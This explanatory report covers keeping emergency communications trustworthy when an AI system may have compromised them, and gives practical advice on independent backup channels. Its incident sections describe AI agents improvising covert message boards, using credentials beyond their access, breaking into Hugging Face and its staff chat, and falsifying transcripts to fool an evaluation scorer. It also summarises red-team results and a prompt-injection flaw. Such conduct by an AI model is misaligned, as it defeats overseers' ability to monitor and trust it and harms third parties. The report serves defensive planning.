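# Emergency coordination when an AI system may control the communication channels

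## What does it mean for an AI system to control the channels?

Emergency coordination means getting people in different organisations to agree on an action and carry it out during a crisis. In an emergency caused by an AI system, they would normally do this by email, workplace chat, video call and telephone. All of these run on computers, and a capable AI system that is misbehaving may have gained access to some of them. It may then be able to read, block, alter or fake the messages responders send to plan how to stop it.

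Suppose the security lead at an AI lab finds that a model running on a rented computing cluster has used passwords nobody gave it. The surest way to stop the model is for the cloud provider hosting the cluster to cut the cluster's network link. Normally, the lead would raise the problem in the company chat, get an executive's approval there and send the provider a request. But the lab's engineers use the model as an assistant in that chat, and the lead can't tell how much more of the chat it can access with the passwords. If the lead posts the plan there, the model may read it before the provider receives the request.

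A channel is any means by which responders exchange messages, together with the devices, accounts and networks it depends on. For example, the lead's chat depends on endpoints, the phones and computers at either end, where messages are readable even if they are encrypted in transit. It also depends on the lab's identity provider, the central system that logs staff into their other tools. An adversary who controls an endpoint or the identity provider can control the chat without attacking the chat itself. Channel compromise means that an adversary can read, block, alter or fake messages on a channel, by any route.

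### Who has to reach whom

The lead needs only one outside organisation, but a larger incident would need many. The lab knows the model and can usually stop it on the lab's own machines. Cloud providers own the machines that labs rent, and telecoms operators carry the traffic between them, so either can cut a system off from outside. Once a system has spread, operators of other infrastructure are needed too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, names five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production and electric power. Shutting these down would hurt a great many people with no connection to the lab. Gruetzemacher wants each harsher step to require higher-level authority, which would involve governments.

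Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, removing and recovering from a harmful event in computer systems. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the subject into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, and all six require people to communicate.

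| Function | What people do | Who must communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and decide who may disconnect or shut down systems | Leadership, lawyers and suppliers, to settle authority in advance |
| Identify | List assets and risks; learn from exercises and past incidents | Staff, suppliers and other organisations that share warnings |
| Protect | Control access, keep backups and logs, train staff | Trainers and everyone with a duty in an incident |
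| Detect | Watch for suspicious events and declare an incident | Monitoring staff, who must get alerts to the responders |
| Respond | Investigate, contain the damage, remove the cause | Responders, executives, cloud and internet providers, regulators, police |
| Recover | Restore systems and check that they work | Responders, system owners, leadership and critical suppliers |

The lead's request to the provider falls under Respond, specifically the part that Nelson and colleagues call incident coordination, which means telling everyone with a role what is happening and what comes next. They recommend settling the terms of such requests beforehand. A contract should define what a provider may do on a customer's behalf, including whether it may switch off services immediately to contain an incident, and organisations should consider letting providers contain some kinds of incident automatically.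 If a provider already has that authority, the lead has less to discuss with it during an incident. Nelson and colleagues also note that recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas in the older view most incidents were over within a day or two. Responders may therefore need trustworthy channels for weeks or months.

### When an incident becomes a loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are looser. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic results.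 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees: deviations too small to count as national events, harm that people can contain with difficulty, and human extinction.

By the narrow definition, the lead is not facing a loss of control as long as one message to the provider would easily end the incident. For that to work, the message must arrive, the provider must believe it, and the model must not have moved in the meantime. Whether an incident counts as a loss of control therefore depends partly on the state of the channels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related argument that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Channel compromise could plausibly cause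 this, because the lab and the provider would both still have working switches but be unable to agree to use them.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities. It also judged, in February 2026, that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control. An incident in July has made that judgement look dated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents spent days inside the servers of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, and gained credentials to its messaging platform.

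### Four powers over a channel

Four terms from computer security describe what a good channel provides. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can read a message. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorization. Availability means that the channel works when people need it. Authentication means establishing that a message comes from its claimed sender and has not been changed. A textbook chapter, InformIT's *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, sorts attacks into interception, interruption, modification and fabrication, which on a channel amount to reading, blocking and altering messages and impersonating senders.

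An AI system that reads messages without delaying or changing them destroys confidentiality but gives responders no reason to suspect anything. It can learn when the provider will cut the link, who has the authority to approve the cutoff, and which of its activities the lab hasn't noticed. It could use the minutes before the cutoff to act elsewhere. It would also learn how each person writes, which would help it impersonate them later.

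Blocking takes away availability, wholly or in part. The lead will pick up a telephone if the whole chat stops working, but if only the request to the provider disappears, the lead sees a sent message and assumes somebody is dealing with it. Delay can have much the same effect, since an order to cut a link may be useless half an hour late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes this among the ways control fails, describing a case in which the person in charge has the right information and gives the right order, but something impedes the order before it takes effect.

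Altering a message attacks its integrity. If an adversary changes one digit of the cluster's identification number in transit, the provider cuts off the wrong cluster and reports success, and both sides believe the model has stopped. An adversary who can edit old messages can also change the record of who approved what, which responders will rely on the next morning.

Impersonation defeats authentication. An impersonator could tell the provider, in the lead's name, that the alarm was false, or forge a stop order (an instruction to halt a model, a computing cluster or a network link) aimed at machines the responders need. Once people discover a forgery, they also begin to doubt genuine orders, and a provider that has been fooled once will reasonably hesitate over the next urgent request.

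None of this requires unusual access. In *CONTRA* (2026), a study in which testers attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses, an agent connected to the workplace chat tool Slack leaked private messages into public channels, edited a colleague's message, deleted messages in bulk and impersonated users. Seven of the testers' eight attacks on this setup succeeded. Because the testers had tampered with the agent's configuration, the study doesn't measure how often an agent would do such things unprompted, but it does show how much an ordinary assistant's access to a chat tool allows.

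Encryption is of limited help here. According to Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, designers of internet protocols assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between two machines, but that the machines themselves are not compromised. Encryption works well against such an attacker. The lead's worry is that the model is already at one end of the conversation, with an account in the chat or control of somebody's laptop, and Rescorla and Korver thought protection in that situation extraordinarily difficult. Arkko and Farrell (2020) later cautioned in *RFC 3552 additions* that a threat model confined to the network may not entirely match present conditions.

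### False logs and false summaries

An AI system can also mislead responders without interfering with the messages between them. Responders learn what is happening from logs, the records that computers keep of their own activity, and from the alerts and summaries that other software produces from those logs. Nelson and colleagues observe that there are generally so many suspicious events that organisations should use software to filter them down to a number people can read. They also recommend gathering logs on a relatively small number of servers. This is sound advice against most intruders, but it lets an adversary that controls the filter or those servers decide what every responder sees.

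The risk is greater where a lab uses AI to summarise the night's alerts. The summariser may be another copy of the model under suspicion, or it may be working from text that the suspect model wrote. The lead and the executive can then meet privately, with no devices in the room, and still rely on false information. Laboratory results give some reason to take this seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. A paper logbook, which the NIST guidance by Nelson and colleagues lists among the ways to record a response, offers modest protection because software cannot edit it.

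### Outages and human intruders

In an ordinary outage, messages fail to arrive and people notice, but any that get through are genuine. Responders can move to any other working channel without having to doubt what they have already said. A compromised channel may appear to work normally while the messages it delivers are not to be trusted, so the replacement must also be out of the adversary's reach. The two cases can be hard to tell apart during an incident. For example, an internal software repository at OpenAI went down on July 4, 2026 because of sustained activity by AI agents, which had been using it to pass messages to one another.

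Security teams have long dealt with human intruders who read their mail, and much of what they do also works against an AI system. The differences are mainly speed and number. One person in the lab's chat can follow only a few conversations, has to sleep, and would struggle to write convincingly as thirty employees at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, Hugging Face reconstructed the July intrusion and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in roughly two and a half days, or one every twelve seconds. *Deviant Machines* (2026) puts the traffic among the agents at more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. These figures measure volume and are weak evidence of how well the agents could have deceived anyone. Human intruders also use automated tools. Still, responders should not assume that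 an AI system is too busy to read everything. It may not have needed to break in either, since many labs give their models accounts.

### The price of suspicion

The lead does not know whether the model can read the chat. Asking colleagues in the chat whether it is safe would not help, because a forged reassurance looks exactly like a real one. A proper investigation takes hours, and Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, so the lead has to act before knowing whether the chat is safe.

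Staying on a compromised chat reveals the plan to the model, but leaving a sound one means losing the quickest way to reach colleagues when they are most needed. Let *p* be the probability that the model is reading the chat, *L* the harm if it obtains the plan, and *M* the harm from the disruption of leaving, which occurs whether or not the suspicion is right. Leaving is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *M*. For example, if a leaked plan would do twenty times as much harm as an hour spent finding people by other means, leaving is better whenever *p* is above 5 percent. This calculation assumes that leaving is itself safe, which it may not be, because a model that can read the chat can also detect when the security team suddenly goes quiet.

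In practice, people tend to wait for better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided that the agents' evaluation did not need to stop. They may have had little to guide them. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had found no clear thresholds in the industry's published frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

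Nobody on call at two in the morning can estimate *p* or *L* well, but a lab can reduce *M*, the burden of leaving, in advance. If the staff already have a tested out-of-band channel, one that shares no devices, accounts or networks with the systems under suspicion, the lead can reasonably act on a fairly weak hunch. A lead who must first find the provider's telephone number will want to be much surer before acting.

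## Has anything like this happened?

For years, human intruders have read responders' messages and joined their calls. The nearest case involving AI came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and obtained working credentials for its employee chat platform. The agents seem to have been looking for help with a test, and to have had little interest in the people who might stop them.

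### Intruders on the response call

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals data from large companies and uses it to extort money. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, describe the group in *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory they revised in July 2025 with partners in Canada, Australia and Britain. According to the revised version, the group's members often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for any discussion of their intrusion. They also "frequently join incident remediation and response calls and teleconferences". The agencies think the members probably do this to learn how the security team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in.

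A stranger on the call can go unnoticed because a large incident brings together staff, contractors and consultants who may never have met. The intruders sometimes create new accounts for the purpose and back them up with fake social media profiles. In some earlier intrusions, the group also controlled the identity provider, which let it sign in to any account and keep doing so after passwords changed. A responder checking the participant list could then have seen only the names of real colleagues.

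Microsoft had described the same habit in March 2022, in an account of Lapsus$, a group that broke into several large technology companies. Members joined victims' crisis calls and internal discussion boards to follow the response. Microsoft thought this also let them gauge how much the victim knew and gave them a place to make their extortion demands. Lapsus$ broke into Microsoft too, and announced it publicly while Microsoft's staff were already investigating the compromised account. The announcement prompted the staff to cut the intruders off partway through. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, examined the group's attacks in 2023 and found a loose organisation that included several juveniles, which suggests that eavesdropping on a response doesn't take great resources.

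Hackers who work for governments tend to be quieter. Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, began an attack on Microsoft in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on January 12, 2024. By then the group had copied email from senior executives and from security and legal staff, without joining a call or posting anything that might have revealed its access. Investigators traced the theft through email logs and concluded that the group had at first been looking for what Microsoft knew about it. In March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to try to get further into the company's systems.

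Switching from chat to the telephone may not be safe either. In November 2024, the US authorities announced that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several telephone companies. The hackers had taken customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests, which could reveal whom investigators suspect. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, later wrote that the agency had first found the same hackers on federal government networks, before anyone had connected them with the telephone companies.

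### A message board in the package store

The OpenAI incident began with agents leaving notes for one another, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to isolate them from the rest of its systems, but the agents shared an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent on a training run on May 12 needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a message in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They needed only the shared login that OpenAI had given them to fetch packages.

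OpenAI later concluded that training had encouraged the habit. It had taught its models to collaborate through an official tool, and they had apparently started doing the same through whatever shared storage they could find. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of improvised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents giving each other data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

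Employees saw signs of this well before July. Around May 26, an internal team watched an agent use the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders found the board again after the June 27 alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation, a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, did not need to stop. OpenAI has since learned that agents had gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, and that for another week they used it to run commands there and traded credentials over the board.

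Late on July 4 the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders investigating the crash on July 5 found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other unauthorised changes. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt store running within hours. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. The response was quick by ordinary standards, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

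One team had seen the board in May and responders had correctly identified it in June, but the leaders who needed this information on July 5 did not have it. No AI system had blocked or altered a message between these people. OpenAI has since set out to correct this communication failure. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk that OpenAI executives gave in August, gives a slightly different account, in which the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Both accounts may be true if the engineers who removed the agents' ability to post knew what the agents had been posting but their superiors did not.

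The shutdown lasted only a few days. On July 8, agents found another way to leave notes in the rebuilt store, one that the new restrictions did not cover. OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the first board was running, which may be why they thought of it.

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) argues that OpenAI repeatedly failed to monitor, detect and respond to activity that took place on its own infrastructure, in English or something close to it. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents and one odd note in a package store in May would have been easy to dismiss. The criticism is harder to answer from June 27 onwards, because responders by then knew what the board was for and could have decided to close it without further investigation.

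### Inside Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the new board. Early the next day, a Saturday, agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose its own credentials, and at 16:07 UTC they ran their first command on it. At 21:06 they confirmed that they had a working token for the company's staff messaging platform. (A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password.) By 16:28 on Sunday, a little over 24 hours after the first command, they had every type of token the platform uses.

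The agents also found a credential for Hugging Face's identity provider on Saturday evening. On Sunday night they connected a machine they controlled to the company's virtual private network, which let them reach internal systems. A Hugging Face engineer who logged in from home to deal with the intrusion would probably have relied on the identity provider, the private network and the internal systems.

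A messaging token's permissions determine what an agent can do with it, and OpenAI does not list them. Some tokens only let a program post in one channel, while others let it read whatever a particular employee can read, and write in that employee's name. The *CONTRA* tests showed how much harm an agent can do with access that broad, but OpenAI's account contains no sign that agents altered messages or impersonated anyone at Hugging Face.

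OpenAI reports only that agents accessed the platform. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* gives more detail. For it, eight researchers reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left in public view on the web, and found that agents had searched Hugging Face's Slack for information on their evaluation. Hugging Face confirmed to the researchers that the code matched the findings of its own investigation. Because such code is better evidence of what the agents requested than of what they received, it is fairly safe to conclude that they searched the company's chat, but much less clear which messages they read.

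In its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had closed the flaws, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. The disclosure doesn't mention staff messages or any change in how the responders communicated, so it is unclear whether they planned these steps on the platform the agents had the keys to.

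The agents may have had little to overhear. In a disclosure dated Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face said it had detected the attack earlier that week. The attack was already fading by then. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they could identify. Activity on the message board then fell steeply towards the end of July 13. The agents' access and the response to it probably overlapped for a day or so at most.

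Like Scattered Spider, these agents got into a victim's workplace chat and searched it. Scattered Spider looks for discussion of its own intrusion, while the agents, as far as the evidence shows, looked for discussion of a test. But an agent able to search Slack for the name of an evaluation could also have searched it for the security team's plans.

The evidence strongly suggests that the agents were trying to cheat. Wijk and colleagues read the recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, reached a similar view. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted Carreira as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. The incident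 shows that agents can get into the staff chat of a well-known technology company over a weekend. It is poor evidence of how agents would use that chat to defeat a response, because these agents had a different aim and met the responders late, if at all.

### Two companies investigating one attack

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but did not know which model powered them. OpenAI learned of the announcement and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) follows the executives' August talk in dating this contact to July 16, while the later technical report dates it to July 17. On either date, the two companies were in touch over a working channel, but neither knew that OpenAI's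 agents had carried out the attack.

The next alert at OpenAI came on Sunday, July 19, at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They had regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents, whose runs had ended days before, had left in the package store.

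Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours since the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm that morning. Tampering with that tool might have silenced later alarms, but OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials or got into its employees' email or chat.

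OpenAI's three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, and the break-in at Hugging Face all happened on weekends. This is probably a coincidence, but it made coordination harder, because responders who are away from work have to find one another before they can discuss anything. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that, among other changes, a serious signal would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

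In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for their messages. That day they also found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside storage account, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and that it had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account in its investigation. The two companies then realized they had been working on the same case. OpenAI announced this publicly on July 21, ten days after its agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server.

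Nobody had interfered with the contact between the companies. Hugging Face knew a good deal about the attacker but not who owned it, and OpenAI, which did own it, didn't know there had been an attack. If Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server addresses by July 17, the companies might have identified the owner three days earlier by comparing addresses that day. But a customer asking about its data has no obvious reason to offer a list of its internal servers, and a company involved in a criminal investigation has good reasons not to share its evidence with every customer who asks.

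The matching credentials were good evidence that the two investigations were related, but they would not have reliably shown who a caller was, because the agents knew them too. The Swarm traces researchers also found Hugging Face keys in the code, which had been on the public web for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked, but a stranger could still have quoted them to pose as a fellow investigator.

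### How many agents, and how far they falsified the record

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' side of the incident comes from Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on July 8. Roughly 1,200 of them took part in the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents then active on the board joined in.

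The agents were organised somewhat like a human response team. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that took on its work often passed parts of it to others. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments for the group, even though doing so would probably spoil their own results. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid getting in one another's way, but this did not always work, and some of the cooperation broke down into conflict. Even so, hundreds of agents agreed on a common project within a day, over a channel they had improvised.

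The agents also put great effort into falsifying records. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcript of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcript. Some developed a way to make it show one command while they ran another. In a summary published the day after the full report, Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 96 transcripts with false entries of this kind, over 7 percent of the total. The false entries the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the transcripts' source.

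OpenAI gives a more favourable account, reporting that none of the tampering it observed with the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries outside investigators found in 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, unless the two are describing different records. Responders who have to reconstruct an incident need to know which copy of a log the agents could not alter.

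Leech and Fraser treat the tampering as lying and count it among the reasons to call this the most severe case of misalignment so far. Wijk and colleagues are more cautious about whom the agents meant to deceive. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about transcript tampering always concerned the automated scorer. Deception aimed at people was rare. A representative example among the worst cases was an agent that proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. Their reading of the agents' intent is probably the better one, but intent matters less to responders, because a false entry written to fool a scoring program will also fool a tired engineer.

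The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and almost all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received dated from July 7 to 13. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They accepted no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training, the events of July 19 or OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The account of what responders and their leaders knew on June 27 and July 5 therefore comes only from OpenAI. Much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but an outsider with access to the responders' messages could explain much more about why the warning went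 astray.

### A wiki and some government websites

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that during 2026 agents probed the websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five US states, sometimes breaking the sites' explicit rules. Agents also made two crude hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education database and Canada's national library and archives, and both failed. The researchers found no case in which agents obtained anything that was not already public. Public websites are very different from the systems officials use to talk to one another, so these incidents provide very little evidence about whether agents could listen in on a government's response.

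A closer parallel comes from a small volunteer wiki in Germany, although it involved one person cleaning up a site rather than an emergency response. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to share answers during a web search test. The researchers think these agents were probably separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Agents realised that the site's owner was deleting their messages, and they set up regular signals to find out when someone would shut them down. Some also impersonated the site's moderators.

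## What makes a backup channel separate?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they found a credential for its identity provider as well as tokens for its staff chat. If Hugging Face's responders had moved to a second chat tool with the same login, the agents might have followed them. A backup channel helps against an adversary only if the adversary can't reach it the same way it reached the first. An organisation can check this in advance by tracing what each channel depends on.

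### Official guidance

National agencies have recommended out-of-band channels for years, usually in a sentence or two. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US civilian agencies, lists out-of-band communications among the preparations for a major incident and calls for quarterly communications tests. NIST's current guidance, by Nelson and colleagues, cites these playbooks as examples. It also recommends arranging in advance how to coordinate with everyone an incident affects, but leaves the choice of mechanism to the organisation.

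The newest advice is CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), published in September with the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It tells service providers to set up and regularly test backup methods for when their main systems are "degraded or compromised". The examples include backup email, text messages, phone trees, radios and conference lines. These vary widely in how separate they are, from a radio, which shares almost nothing with the company's email, to a backup mailbox, which may share everything except the address.

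British advice is mainly about outages. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* warns that the usual channels may be unavailable and suggests phone lines, messaging apps or social media instead. That is reasonable if email has stopped working, but if an intruder is reading the email, responders also need to know whether the intruder can read the messaging app.

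Definitions of "out-of-band" vary in the same way. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, requires a path independent of the network that may be compromised. A secure messaging app on a compromised laptop could meet this definition if the laptop used a different network. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, sets a higher standard. It describes out-of-band channels as not having the same vulnerability or exposure as ordinary ones, so a compromise of the ordinary channel will not affect them. This is the right standard for an AI emergency, but NIST describes out-of-band channels as already meeting it, and a lab has to check whether its own channels do.

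Few organisations are required to do so. NIST sorts its controls into baselines, the minimum sets for systems of low, moderate and high importance. According to CSF Tools' *SC-37*, the control on out-of-band channels is in none of them. CSF Tools' *SC-47* sets out a related control on alternate communications paths, which appears only in the high baseline for operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. By contrast, The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-161 Rev 1 SC-47* shows that cloud services sold to the US government at the moderate and high levels must try to avoid a single point of failure in their telecoms. A cloud company could meet that requirement by buying a second line from another carrier, and still have no channel that an intruder couldn't reach.

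### Tracing dependencies

A lab can trace dependencies by listing everything each channel needs and looking for entries that appear more than once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2026) guide for operators of power, water and other infrastructure includes a useful test. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches or servers, and if nobody can control the critical network's backup power from the other network. The guide also lists services that industrial systems often share with office networks, including logins, name lookup, security certificates, clocks and storage. Most of these services matter for a lab's communications too.

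Suppose staff at the lab where the security lead found the misbehaving model believe they have three channels: the company chat, a video-calling service from another vendor, and their mobile phones. The lab's trace might look like this.

| Dependency | Company chat | Video calls | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Work laptop or phone | Work laptop or phone | Work phone |
| Account | Company account | Company account | Number on the company's contract |
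| Identity provider | The company's | The company's | None to make a call, but the company's to manage the phone |
| Hosting cloud | Cloud A | Cloud B | The carrier's own systems |
| Name lookup | Company and public servers | Company and public servers | The carrier's own systems |
| Telephone or internet carrier | Carrier X, through the office | Carrier X, through the office | Carrier X |
| Electric power | Office supply | Office supply | Phone battery and the mast's supply |
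| Contact list | Chat directory | Chat directory | Chat directory |

An adversary that controls the identity provider might also reach the phones, even though a call needs no login. Companies usually manage work phones with software that can install apps or wipe a lost handset, and the administrators of that software sign in through the identity provider. The lab could remove this link by buying phones that it never enrols in the management software.

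The chat and the video service run on different clouds, which helps, but the lab should also ask which cloud it rents the suspect cluster from. If the model has got into the systems of Cloud A, which hosts the chat, the chat is in danger even if nobody at the lab has lost a password. Name lookup, which turns a name such as a company's web address into the number of a machine, is easy to forget because it normally works. Whoever controls it can make a working service impossible to find or send staff to the wrong one.

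All three channels also depend on Carrier X. After Salt Typhoon, a lab can't assume its telephone company is free of intruders, and the Australian centre tells infrastructure operators to treat any carrier's service as "untrusted and potentially hostile". Putting some of the phones on a second carrier would be a cheap improvement.

The contact list is the part of the plan most likely to make it fail. A lead who leaves the chat can't look up the executive's mobile number, because it is in the chat directory. According to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*, the NCSC recommends keeping response plans offline for this sort of reason. Yet Rob Derbyshire, technology chief at the British firm Securus Communications, told SC Media UK that many customers still keep such plans on shared drives. A printed card with a dozen numbers fixes the problem,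 as long as somebody replaces it when people change jobs.

Tracing dependencies on paper will miss some, so the lab also has to switch systems off. The Australian centre recommends isolating all vital systems at once from time to time, because testing one alone may not reveal every dependency. A lab could suspend the response team's company accounts for a morning and see who can still reach whom. Nelson and colleagues suggest a written procedure for rebuilding the main login system in an emergency, and this test would show whether the people carrying it out can talk to each other as they work.

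### Facebook in 2021 and Rogers in 2022

Two large outages show that even companies that build networks can miss a shared dependency. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, then Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained the cause the next day in a company post, "More details about the October 4 outage". During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug let the command through.

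Facebook's name lookup servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, which is sensible when one site has a fault. This time they all withdrew. The servers were still running, but nobody could find them, and many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate relied on the same lookup. Janardhan reported that Facebook's out-of-band network, meant for reaching its equipment in an emergency, was also down, without giving the reason.

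Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Janardhan thought the delay was worth accepting for better protection on ordinary days. The company had often rehearsed major failures, but never the loss of its entire backbone.

On July 8, 2022, an error during an upgrade overloaded the core routers at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, and more than 12 million customers lost service for about a day. Canada's telecoms regulator commissioned a review from the consultancy Xona Partners and published a summary in 2024. The review found that mobile and fixed-line services ran through the same core. The management network, which engineers needed to find and fix the fault remotely, ran through it too.

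Rogers staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections, so the people managing the incident could not communicate properly in its first hours. The company eventually sent SIM cards from competing carriers to its remote sites. A Rogers manager with a mobile, a home internet connection and an office line might have counted three channels that morning, but all three would have depended on the same routers.

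### AI assistants in the meeting

Many workplaces now give AI assistants access to their channels to take meeting notes, sort email and answer questions in chat rooms. A dependency list from a few years ago would not have included these assistants. An assistant that takes notes receives every word of a call and may store a transcript where all the invitees can search it. One that sorts email reads each message as it arrives, including login codes. A chat assistant may have access to every room its user can open. The company granted this access itself, so security software has no obvious reason to raise an alarm.

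The worst case for a lab is an assistant that runs on the model under suspicion. The copy in the chat and the copy on the rented cluster run separately, and neither automatically has access to the information the other has received. But OpenAI's agents passed notes through a store of software packages, and an assistant that can write to a shared document could pass notes in much the same way.

An assistant built on another company's model is less of a worry, though the suspect model might still be able to read the assistant's transcripts. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the assistant through the text it reads. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a single email make the assistant reveal company data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers.

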